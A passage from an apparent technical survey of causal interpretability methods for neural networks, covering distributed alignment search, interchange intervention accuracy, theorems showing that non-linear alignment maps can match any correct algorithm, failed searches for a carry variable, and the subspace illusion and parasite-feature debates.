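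The reverse swap is stronger evidence. Copying the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14, and never made Llama more likely to name a month. Swaps produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Results of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. A calculation that only moved around a circle of twelve months would have lost that difference. The swaps also helped to explain Llama's mistakes. For questions that it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. In these cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

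Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama encodes the sum as positions on several circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like clock hands that turn at different speeds. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the circle with period 2 encodes whether the sum is odd or even. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of its total, to zero cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. When Feucht and colleagues used the circles to steer Llama towards a different sum, they had to multiply the signal by ten, so later layers may also use information outside these directions.

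The study rules out moving around the circle as the main calculation at layer 18, at least for this model and for questions that count forwards. It does not explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

### Shortcuts and competing mechanisms

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared possible algorithms by the errors each would cause. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a model could convert both lengths to one unit, or it could combine two rough cues, that 110 is the larger number and that a metre is the larger unit. These cues conflict most when the lengths are nearly equal, and the models they tested made most of their errors on those comparisons.

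They then fitted simple formulas to the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. On close comparisons of metric lengths, the directions of the two cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences, while features based on the converted lengths explained only about 3%. Interventions supported this result, since swapping subspaces for the difference in numbers and the difference in units shifted the answers more effectively than swapping subspaces for the alternatives. A researcher who tested only the conversion algorithm might have found a fair match on easy comparisons, where both accounts predict the same answers.

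Sometimes a search finds a match for every candidate mechanism. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, gave models short stories in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer goes by "she". The models then had to choose the technician's pronoun in a new sentence. They could retrieve the pronoun the story gave the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or use the one stereotypically associated with the job. Trinley and colleagues searched for each mechanism with Boundless DAS, which learned the sizes of the subspaces. With three possible pronouns, random guessing would score about 33%.

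In Llama-3.1 8B, all three mechanisms matched best at layer 8, with IIAs of 0.78 for retrieval, 0.78 for recency and 0.74 for stereotype. In Gemma-2 9B, the IIAs reached 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. A high score for one mechanism therefore did not rule out the others. On one set of stories, retrieval and stereotype predicted different pronouns for the same source, yet in Qwen2.5-7B the subspaces trained for them scored 0.93 and 1.00. Either the model contained both mechanisms, or the training could find a way to produce whichever pronoun was set as the target.

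Trinley and colleagues froze each learned rotation and tested it on stories designed to isolate the other mechanisms. On the stories that isolated recency, Qwen's recency rotation scored 0.90, while the other two scored 0.32 and 0.39. The retrieval and stereotype rotations tended to succeed and fail together across models, so their subspaces probably overlap. These results are better evidence for a separate recency mechanism than for three separate mechanisms.

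A weighted mixture of all three influences accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. To build the mixture, Trinley and colleagues swapped whole hidden states without any learned rotation. The mixture's success therefore supports the claim that the three influences together predict behaviour, but adds little evidence for the particular subspaces.

Giving DAS fewer dimensions makes accidental matches less likely. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used only one dimension in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested pairs such as "the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are" across four models and fifteen languages. A direction learned in one language also changed grammatical choices in others, and the effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax. This is evidence that the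 direction does more than promote the English words "is" and "are". The effect was much weaker when they replaced the correct endings with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", or used a different grammatical construction. They measured changes in the odds of each word instead of IIA, so their scores cannot be compared with the others here.

### Failed searches for the carry

Schoolchildren add 17 and 75 by adding 7 and 5, writing down 2 and carrying 1. The carry is an obvious variable to look for in a language model, but researchers have had little success finding it.

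In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, DAS used 16 dimensions for the carry. Its best score in Gemma-2 2B was 35%, which Mueller and colleagues judged no better than chance, and its best in Llama was 65%. The non-linear training that helped with countries did not improve on Llama's score. Even the 65% is misleading, because half the test pairs were like the base 17 + 75 and the source 11 + 71, which differ in the carry but have the same tens digits. Without the carry, the base gives 82 instead of 92, and 82 is also the source's answer, so a subspace that held only the answer's tens digit would pass. Mueller and colleagues concluded that DAS had probably found this digit, because the match failed completely on the other half of the pairs, which were chosen at random. A subspace for the tens digit would pass nearly all of the first half and few of the second, or a little over 50% in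 total.

Dalton (2026) reported a clearer failure in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which wrote out its working as it added four-digit numbers. One version had learned from example answers, and the other had gone through further training, ending with reinforcement learning. From the end of the prompt, probes could predict the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the first version and 74% in the second, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

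Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The best candidate in both versions was at layer 7, just before the model computed the relevant column. On 64 new pairs, swaps there produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases (one pair) for the first version and 12.5% (eight pairs) for the second. A swap that did nothing would have scored 0%, so the second result is better than no effect but far from a usable match. The learned subspaces took up just over half of the 4,096 dimensions. Scores were similarly low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, on the separate pairs Dalton had used to choose between candidates, so the poor results were not caused by a good match failing to generalize to new problems.

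Choosing the wrong subspace cannot be the whole explanation either, because Dalton also replaced entire hidden states at the eight tokens before the column, and this never produced the predicted answer in the main test at layer 27. Dalton had first tried every layer on a small set of problems. Dalton notes that the carry might be spread over more tokens or layers, or that the models might not use a carry at all. The models might also read the carry from their own working, which often contains phrases such as "carry over 1". Swapping a few hidden states would leave most of that text intact. In the version with further training, blocking attention to statements about carries disturbed the later reasoning more than blocking attention to random passages did.

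The work on months suggests a simpler explanation for Llama. If one circle gives the last digit of a sum and others with longer periods give its approximate size, together they determine the answer without a separate carry. DAS would then have been searching for a carry variable that people use when adding on paper but Llama doesn't need.

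## Proofs that matches are too easy to find or not unique

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can fail to find a variable such as the carry because it tries only rotations of the hidden state. If every invertible map is allowed, a match exists under fairly mild conditions, whether or not anyone can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for every algorithm that gives the right answers, including algorithms whose intermediate steps are all different.

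### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, including chains of them, where the value copied into one run comes from another run that already contains a swap. For any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions, some alignment map re-describes the network's hidden states so that every such intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts. The map must treat each layer separately and cannot re-describe the inputs or outputs, so the match can't come from relabelling the network's answers.

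In plain words, the conditions are:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the remaining layers give that answer without a tie.
4. The network has enough room. Each variable in the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, with causes in earlier layers than their effects, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
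5. The network answers every input correctly.

The paper's abstract describes the result as matching any network to any algorithm, but the fifth condition limits the theorem to algorithms whose answers agree with the network's.

The second condition is the most likely to fail. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly chosen weights and unlimited numerical precision meets it with probability 1. They have no such proof for trained networks, but in a small network trained on hierarchical equality, they compared the hidden states of 1.28 million random inputs and found no two identical. Nine further samples gave the same result.

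The hand-wired equality network does fail it. Its first two neurons hold (0, 0) whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the first layer no longer records which pair it was. Consider an algorithm that stores A1 and makes all its comparisons in the last step. For the base (0, 0, 0, 0), its answer stays at 1 if A1 comes from the source (0, 0, 0, 0), and changes to 0 if A1 comes from (1, 1, 0, 0). The network has the same hidden state on both sources, so no map could make the two swaps come out differently. When a network discards information, this therefore rules out some algorithms, whatever maps the researcher allows.

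The third condition can also fail. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using a hidden state with far fewer dimensions, so there may be some tokens that no hidden state can make the most likely. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

### How the proof builds a map

The construction is easiest to follow for an algorithm with one internal variable. Suppose a network solves the equality task on inputs of 0 and 1 and, unlike the hand-wired one, keeps all sixteen inputs distinct at some layer. The algorithm stores B1, which records whether A1 equals A2, and does everything else in its last step. We want to pair B1 with a single coordinate u of the re-described hidden state, and we call the remaining coordinates w.

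1. Number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading each as a binary number, so that (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13. By the second condition, each input has its own hidden state.
2. Re-describe the hidden state for input n by setting u to n and every coordinate in w to n as well. Now u alone identifies the input, and therefore also fixes the value of B1.
3. Write down what each swap produces. Copying u from source m into base n gives the pair (m, n). When m and n differ, which happens in 240 of the 256 combinations, no ordinary run produces this pair, so we may choose which hidden state it stands for.
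4. For each of the 240 pairs, run the algorithm on base n with B1 taken from source m, and note its answer.
5. Find a hidden state from which the later layers give that answer. The third condition guarantees at least one, and because a small enough change to it leaves the answer alone, there are infinitely many. Choose one that is not yet in use and assign it to the pair.
6. Match up all the hidden states and coordinate values that are left over, so that the map is invertible everywhere.

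With the base (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0), the swap gives the pair (4, 13). The algorithm predicts the answer 1, so we assign (4, 13) to a hidden state that leads to 1. A rival algorithm might store whether A1 equals A4 and then compare that with whether A2 equals A3. It predicts 0 for the same swap, so to match it we would assign (4, 13) to a hidden state that leads to 0. The two algorithms disagree about 128 of the 240 pairs, and changing those 128 assignments turns a perfect match with one algorithm into a perfect match with the other, without any change to the network.

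A longer algorithm has variables in several layers, and a swap that alters a hidden state in one layer also affects the next, so Sutter and colleagues build the map layer by layer. At each layer they show that the coordinate paired with a variable determines its value, that the spare coordinates still determine the values of all earlier variables, and that running the later layers will give the algorithm's answer. They leave a layer unchanged if it has no variable to hold. The first condition ensures that there are always enough hidden states, because if the inputs can be listed, so can all the swaps, whereas the hidden states leading to any one answer are too numerous for any list.

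The map is in effect a lookup table. The builder runs the algorithm in step 4 and stores the result, and the later layers only convert the chosen hidden state into the answer the builder has already computed. Putnam also grouped a rock's states to fit a chosen computation, but his grouping covered only one run. This map passes the counterfactual tests that Chalmers added, and it gives each variable a separate coordinate.

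### What the theorem does not prove

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a map learned on some inputs would work on others. Their construction requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and of how the later layers respond to them, and they call the result a form of "extreme overfitting".

The table also grows quickly, since it needs n² − n entries for one variable and n inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token prompts, which would take about 1.6 × 10²⁸ entries. On a real computer, the construction would already have failed at step 2, because a single coordinate has to identify the input and a 32-bit number has only about 4 billion possible values. The literal construction therefore doesn't undermine claims about all the inputs a language model might read.

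Researchers test a match on a sample of a few thousand swaps, not on everything a model might read, and a flexible enough map can fit a sample. When Sutter and colleagues tried to match a trained equality network to the algorithm that stores the first object, their non-linear map got over 99% of swaps right on a training set of 1,000, but no more than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. How strongly a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports a match depends on how many swaps it was measured on, whether those swaps were used in training, and how flexible the map was.

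### The non-linear representation dilemma

The proof does not work for rotations. A rotation is fixed by where it sends each axis, so it cannot be adjusted separately for each of 240 pairs. Allowing only rotations is still just a partial protection. Choosing a 512-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, as DAS did for the attributes of cities, means setting about 1.8 million numbers. That is far less freedom than an arbitrary invertible map offers, but it is still a lot when there are only a few thousand swaps to fit.

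Restricting the search to rotations can also miss variables, because networks can store them in ways that no rotation will separate. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks used "onion" representations, in which the direction of a vector gave the symbol and its order of magnitude gave the position. If the first three positions had the sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the sequence "a b a" would put 1.01 along the direction for "a" and 0.1 along the direction for "b". Changing only the third symbol would mean turning 1.01 into 1, because both copies of "a" lie on the same line and replacing the whole value along that direction would change the first symbol too. A researcher who tried only rotations might wrongly conclude that the network kept no separate record of the first and third symbols.

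It is unclear how common this is in large models. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. Models place months and weekdays on circles, but this doesn't show that the code is non-linear, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate a plane. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that a representation is linear if its features can be added and scaled. By that definition, a feature in a linear representation may take up several dimensions.

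Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss variables the network uses, but if they permit any map, a match may mean nothing. They can choose a map of intermediate complexity, but they have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and they did not resolve it.

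Testing whether networks encode variables linearly is also circular, because the experiment needs an alignment map, and choosing a class of maps presupposes an answer. In one language model, Sutter and colleagues found that the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout. This inclined them towards the linear hypothesis, though they admitted that they could not turn the intuition into an argument. They advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map.

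Searching all maps is the worse side of the dilemma, because if success was guaranteed, it is no evidence that the network stores the variable. A failed search among rotations only leaves open whether the variable is stored in some other way.

### Many matches for one network

Even without an alignment map, a match need not be unique. Suppose a layer has four neurons that hold A1 to A4, and later layers work out the answer correctly. For any group of these neurons, we can define a variable that is 1 if the group contains an even number of 1s. This variable is B1 for the neurons that hold A1 and A2, while for those that hold A1 and A3 it records whether those two objects are the same. The answer depends only on whether the total number of 1s is even, so an algorithm can store the variable for any such group, combine it with the remaining inputs in its last step, and always give the right answer.

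Each of these algorithms passes every swap test. Four neurons form fifteen groups, so fifteen algorithms match the same layer perfectly, and six of them store a comparison between two objects. After any swap, the four neurons hold a combination of values that some ordinary input would also have produced, so these matches don't depend on the unfamiliar hidden states that made the lookup table suspicious.

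Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks trained on Boolean functions, which take 0s and 1s and return a 0 or a 1. Using a term from statistics, they called an explanation identifiable if exactly one algorithm meets the stated criteria for being valid. Their networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that more than one part of a network could reproduce its behaviour, a part could have more than one interpretation, more than one algorithm could match the network under intervention, and a given algorithm could match in more than one place.

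The hand-wired equality network shows how easily this happens. The four neurons in its second layer compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. Here a and b record mismatches in the first and second pairs. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, we can delete the third neuron, the fourth, both or neither, and still get the right answer on all sixteen inputs. Four of the sixteen subsets of these neurons reproduce the behaviour. The interpretation is not unique either. We could let B1 and B2 be 1 for "different" instead of "same", and C would still be 1 exactly when they agree.

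These cases differ in how much they matter. Exchanging the labels "same" and "different" changes only the notation. A researcher who wants the smallest part of the network that performs the task can choose the smallest of the four subsets. But that choice depends on the inputs, because the larger version of the network, which compares shapes, needs the two neurons that look unnecessary here.

The fifteen algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they give different accounts of what the network compares first. Each correctly predicts the results of its own swaps. But a sixteenth description, in which the layer keeps all four inputs separate and makes no comparison, better explains what they have in common. It predicts the results for every group of neurons, while each of the fifteen predicts the results for only one. A researcher who had tested only the algorithm with B1 would have found a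 perfect match and had no reason to suspect that fourteen others also matched.

### When two inputs are always equal

A different problem appears if the tests never vary two variables independently. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system with two inputs, X1 and X2. X1 sets an internal variable X3, which sets the output X5, and X2 has no influence on the output. The only inputs anyone considers are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

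In the proposed algorithm, Y1 sets Y2 and Y2 sets Y3, each copying the one before. The sensible pairing is Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5. Suppose a researcher pairs Y1 with X2 instead. On the input (0, 0), setting Y2 to 1 in the algorithm gives Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1. Setting X3 to 1 in the system gives X2 = 0, X3 = 1 and X5 = 1, which are the same values under this pairing. The other cases also agree, so the match is valid, even though it attributes the output to X2, which has no effect on it. If the system later receives (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the system outputs 1.

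Limits on the alignment map cannot help here, because the researcher re-described nothing and read the wrong variable. The mistake went undetected because the interventions change only the internal variable. Setting X2 to 1 by itself on the input (0, 0) would have exposed it, since X5 would have stayed at 0. But that puts the system in a state outside the agreed inputs, and some researchers distrust results from such states. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition had a related weakness, since two unconnected variables can look like cause and effect if every permitted intervention sets them to the same value.

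The post argues that the match isn't correct just because the algorithm and the system agree on both permitted inputs. Interpretability, it says, is supposed to reveal how a system works, so that we can predict what it will do on untested inputs. For example, a researcher who finds that a network adds two numbers expects it to add other numbers too.

One commenter on the post argued that any match can fail on new inputs. Given any system and a valid match, one can attach a serial number to each of the n permitted inputs, then build a second system that ignores serial numbers up to n but adds 1 to all its values for anything higher. The match holds on every original input and fails on the next one. The commenter concluded that causal claims always rest on assumptions about which inputs can occur. The post's author agreed and suggested that interpretability researchers should think harder about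 those assumptions, but maintained that the puzzle is different, because its match misdescribes the mechanism even where its predictions are right.

Another commenter was willing to accept explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, since a network may have learned a mechanism that usually works and sometimes breaks. The explanation should then state its condition, here that X1 equals X2. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one. That seems right, because if X1 always equals X2, the pairing with X1 and the pairing with X2 satisfy the condition equally well. Stating the condition does help the next researcher see what to vary. The multiple-choice test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, for example, separates the position of the right option from its letter.

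### Whether easy matches are bad news

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but question whether it is a reason for despair. Given a network and an algorithm, the proof specifies which change to the hidden states sets each variable. These changes are modular, meaning that an experimenter can set one variable without changing the others. They also correspond to ideas people understand, such as whether two shapes are the same. Geiger and colleagues value explanations for the control they provide, so they suggest it could be good news that such control is always available.

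They compare the theorem to results known as internal model principles. In 1970, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Researchers usually treat such results as discoveries because the results let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its success at a task.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. An internal model principle is informative if it implies that successful agents have a structure that unsuccessful ones may lack. Under the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every successful network matches every correct algorithm, so we learn nothing about a particular network from a match that we couldn't already infer from its success and the other conditions. We therefore can't use a match to choose between the algorithm that compares A1 with A2 and the one that compares A1 with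 A4.

The control is also less impressive because setting B1 requires a lookup table entry for that base and source, and whoever wrote the entry had to run the algorithm. An experimenter who has done so knows which answer the algorithm requires and could choose any hidden state that produces it. Geiger and colleagues concede part of this point. They allow that the changes may be too complex for anyone to carry out or even calculate, and that this might make us reluctant to say that the proof provides good causal explanations. They also say that Sutter and colleagues found suitable maps very hard to identify in practice. That was true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but for several other algorithms the learned maps were nearly perfect.

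Geiger and colleagues still lean towards counting any such match as an implementation. Their own circuit without B2 tests this view better than the lookup table does, because its map is simple. The map needs only four rows to recover B1 and B2 from D1 (the result for the first pair) and D2 (the final answer), and an experimenter can use it without knowing the input. It also uses a result that the circuit has computed, since D2 depends on whether the second pair matches. As a means of intervening on the circuit, it meets all of Geiger and colleagues' requirements.

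Suppose a fault leaves D1 stuck at 0. Nothing uses D1, so the circuit still answers all sixteen inputs correctly. In the equality algorithm, B1 stuck at 0 would produce wrong answers on the eight inputs whose first pair matches. The translation is still correct because it does not count a stuck D1 as setting B1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 and D2 normally hold (1, 0), so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. With the fault they hold (0, 0), so B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. In the algorithm's terms, a single fault in an unused part has corrupted both comparisons, and the two errors happen to cancel out. The same happens on the other seven inputs whose first pair matches.

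This description is accurate, because an invertible map loses no facts about the circuit, but it is a poor guide to the circuit's parts. It presents one local change as two coordinated ones, hides that D1 is idle, and includes a comparison of the second pair that the circuit never makes separately. It would mislead anyone trying to work out what happens when part of the circuit fails. A rule against enormous lookup tables would not exclude this match, since the map has only four rows. A rule allowing only linear maps would exclude it but would also exclude the onion representations, which the recurrent networks did use.

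## Experiments that produce false matches

Gradient descent can find false matches without a lookup table, which nobody could write out for a real language model. These matches are easiest to recognise in networks that cannot do the task. In the control described earlier, distributed alignment search (DAS) found nothing above chance in small untrained networks, but it searched only over rotations. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues tried more powerful maps.

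### Untrained networks

They built their non-linear maps from reversible neural networks. Each layer computes a learned function of one half of a vector and adds the result to the other half, so subtracting that result undoes the step exactly. Adding or widening layers makes the map more flexible. For the hierarchical equality task, the main map had ten layers of width 16, and the network it was applied to also had 16 neurons per layer. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

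In a trained network, linear maps again gave a much lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for B1 and B2 in the third layer, but the non-linear map scored almost perfectly in all three layers. The linear maps had shown roughly where the network kept the verdicts separate, but this pattern disappeared with the more powerful non-linear map.

Sutter and colleagues then used networks with random weights, whose accuracy is at chance. In the first layer, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for B1 and B2 in the best of five runs. The test swaps were new, so the map had not memorised them. It had probably learned to compare the objects itself. A random layer keeps enough information about the four objects for a flexible map to work out which pairs match. The later layers are also random, but they produce "yes" for some hidden states and "no" for others, so the map can send each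 combination of comparison results to a hidden state that produces the right answer.

The results on language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person named and outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved throughout training. The maps were 64 units wide, and each swap replaced half of the re-described hidden state at a middle layer.

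In untrained models of all four sizes, the IIA was 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the maps still found matches in them after full training, though less accurate ones. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on that model throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. In one untrained model, the error in the search for a map stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped. In one of five retrained copies of the largest model, the search failed although the model could do the task. The test sentences were new but contained names from the training set, and the result for untrained models did not hold when the names were changed.

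Despite the score of 100%, these models do not satisfy the definition of an abstraction. When the source and base are the same input, the network gives its ordinary answer, whatever the map. An untrained model gets about half of these cases wrong, so no map can make it match the algorithm on every swap. The score doesn't reflect this because randomly chosen pairs almost never contain the same input twice. The fault therefore lies in the search and the score rather than in the definition. The search allowed a map that could do the task itself, and the score left out the ordinary runs that would have revealed the mismatch. An IIA above the network's own accuracy is a useful warning sign. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw this with linear maps too, and concluded that even these may partly "learn the task".

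No map worked for the algorithm that stores the first object, and its IIA stayed near 50% in trained equality networks. Training had probably reduced the needed information to very small differences between hidden states. Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distance between hidden states for inputs with the same two verdicts, and for inputs whose verdicts differed. The second distance was about twice the first among the raw inputs, about 19 times the first in the first layer, and about 45 times in the third. The network still gave each input its own hidden state, but a map would have needed very fine detail to tell apart objects that led to the same verdicts. The differences were presumably larger halfway through training, since maps had some success with this algorithm early on and lost it later. A failed search with a powerful map can therefore be informative, even though a successful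 one is not.

### The subspace illusion

Rotations can also produce a false match, and in a network that does its task perfectly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that has three hidden neurons and simply copies its input. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x.

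Only the neuron h3 carries the signal from the input to the output. The neuron h1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The neuron h2 could change the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. The two hidden states differ by 4 in h1 and not at all in h2. A swap along the diagonal between them, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, turns this difference into an increase of 2 in each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal passes every swap, although neither h1 nor h2 normally carries the input to the output, because the swap uses the difference in h1 to change h2, which affects the output.

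Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. The four attention heads that carry the giver's position are in layers 7 and 8, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use their signal to choose a name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups but contributes little. It has 3,072 neurons and its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output.

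DAS searched for a single direction that carries the order of the names, first in this MLP and then in the whole hidden state after layer 8. A successful swap should make GPT-2 choose the wrong name. The first column of numbers shows how far GPT-2's preference for the right name fell on average, where 100% means no preference was left. The second shows how often it chose the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Wrong name chosen |
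|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but swapping all of the MLP's neurons, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect anything downstream also eliminated most of the effect. Neither happened in the hidden state after layer 8, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token has to pass through that state, whereas a signal can bypass the MLP.

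Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, but these usual checks did not reveal the problem. They found similar results when they used 100 dimensions instead of one. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

Makelov and colleagues also found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction in an MLP could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP had almost no effect. A method called ROME overwrites a fact by making a small change to an MLP's weights, and Peter Hase and colleagues had found that it works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit closely resembles a swap along one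 direction, so ROME may work in those layers by opening a dormant path.

### Whether it is an illusion

Several researchers who developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard the results as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. Hidden states vary along many directions across inputs, and there is no reason why these should exclude directions that have no effect on later layers. A faithful direction may therefore have a disconnected part too.

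Wu and colleagues tried to show that even h3 fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The output depends on the hidden state only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) along this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that, with base 1 and source 5, using this part alone moves the output only to 1.8, 20% of the way to 5.

But that figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as a swap along the line that contains the remaining part. The hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ enough along that line to move the output to 5, so h3 passes. The diagonal also passes, so the test cannot distinguish the two in the small network. The output depends on only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of any candidate that affects the output leaves the same line. If the vectors are left short, the diagonal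 reaches 40%, which is better than h3. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and different candidates can leave different lines.

Wu and colleagues also objected that the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The model chose the wrong name after at most 4.2% of swaps in the MLP, compared with 91.6% accuracy on the task and an IIA of about 85% in their own study of Alpaca. They would have called such a result a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that a network often sends one signal through several components. A component that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone, because three such components together would change it. That is a good reason to take the effect seriously, but a researcher who judged matches by IIA would not have mistaken 4.2% for a match.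 The objection applies less to the experiments on facts, where the swaps did change the answer.

Both sides agree that the small network has no uniquely correct description. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating its hidden state makes the diagonal take over the role of h3. In the terms Wu and colleagues use, the network computes x − x + x. The diagonal and h3 each carry a positive copy of x, and the direction at right angles to the diagonal, (1, −1, 0)/√2, carries the negative one. The definition accepts either positive copy and gives no reason to prefer h3. In GPT-2 there is a reason to prefer one description, because a similar re-description would have to mix the MLP's neurons with signals that bypass the MLP. The score therefore should not be read as showing that GPT-2 keeps the order of the names in this MLP. The swap shows only that an experimenter can change the order by intervening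 there.

### Hidden states that no input produces

In the small network, every ordinary hidden state has h2 = 0, but the swap along the diagonal sets it to 2. Satchel Grant and colleagues studied such cases in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a representation is divergent if an intervention activates directions that are inactive when the model runs normally. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which only uses directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which produces hidden states outside the model's usual range and can activate hidden pathways.

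The distinction is needed because good swaps can be divergent too. Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, since h1 and h3 are always equal in an ordinary run. This is harmless because h1 doesn't affect the output, so the state has the same effect as (5, 0, 5). The state (3, 2, 1) gives the same output only through h2, which is inactive in every ordinary run. Checking whether a hidden state is unusual would flag both swaps, so a researcher also has to check whether the unusual part affects the output.

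Even that does not catch every false match, because a swap can leave the model in an ordinary state that a different input would normally produce.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call an apparent feature a parasite feature if it links one direction, which separates inputs, to a causally unrelated direction, which steers outputs. In their introductory example, a competent model uses a subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", and its gender to choose between "he" and "she". It should not use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

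Suppose we give such a model an extra neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before. For simplicity, we consider only this neuron and the direction for grammatical number, where a positive value leads to a singular verb and a negative value to a plural verb.

| Subject | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −2 | +1 | is |
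| woman | +2 | +1 | is |
| women | +2 | −1 | are |

Now consider an absurd algorithm that stores the subject's gender and outputs "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. To test it, take "woman" as the source and "man" as the base, and swap along the direction (1, −1)/√2:

1. The value of "woman" along this direction is (2 − 1)/√2 = 1/√2.
2. The value of "man" is (−2 − 1)/√2 = −3/√2.
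3. Replacing the second value with the first means moving "man" by 4/√2 along the direction, which adds (2, −2).
4. The new state is (−2, 1) + (2, −2) = (0, −1).

The number is now negative, so the model outputs "are", as the algorithm predicts. The reverse swap gives "woman" the state (0, 3), and the model outputs "is", again as predicted. If we test only swaps between a man and a woman, the IIA is 100%, although gender doesn't affect the verb when the model runs normally.

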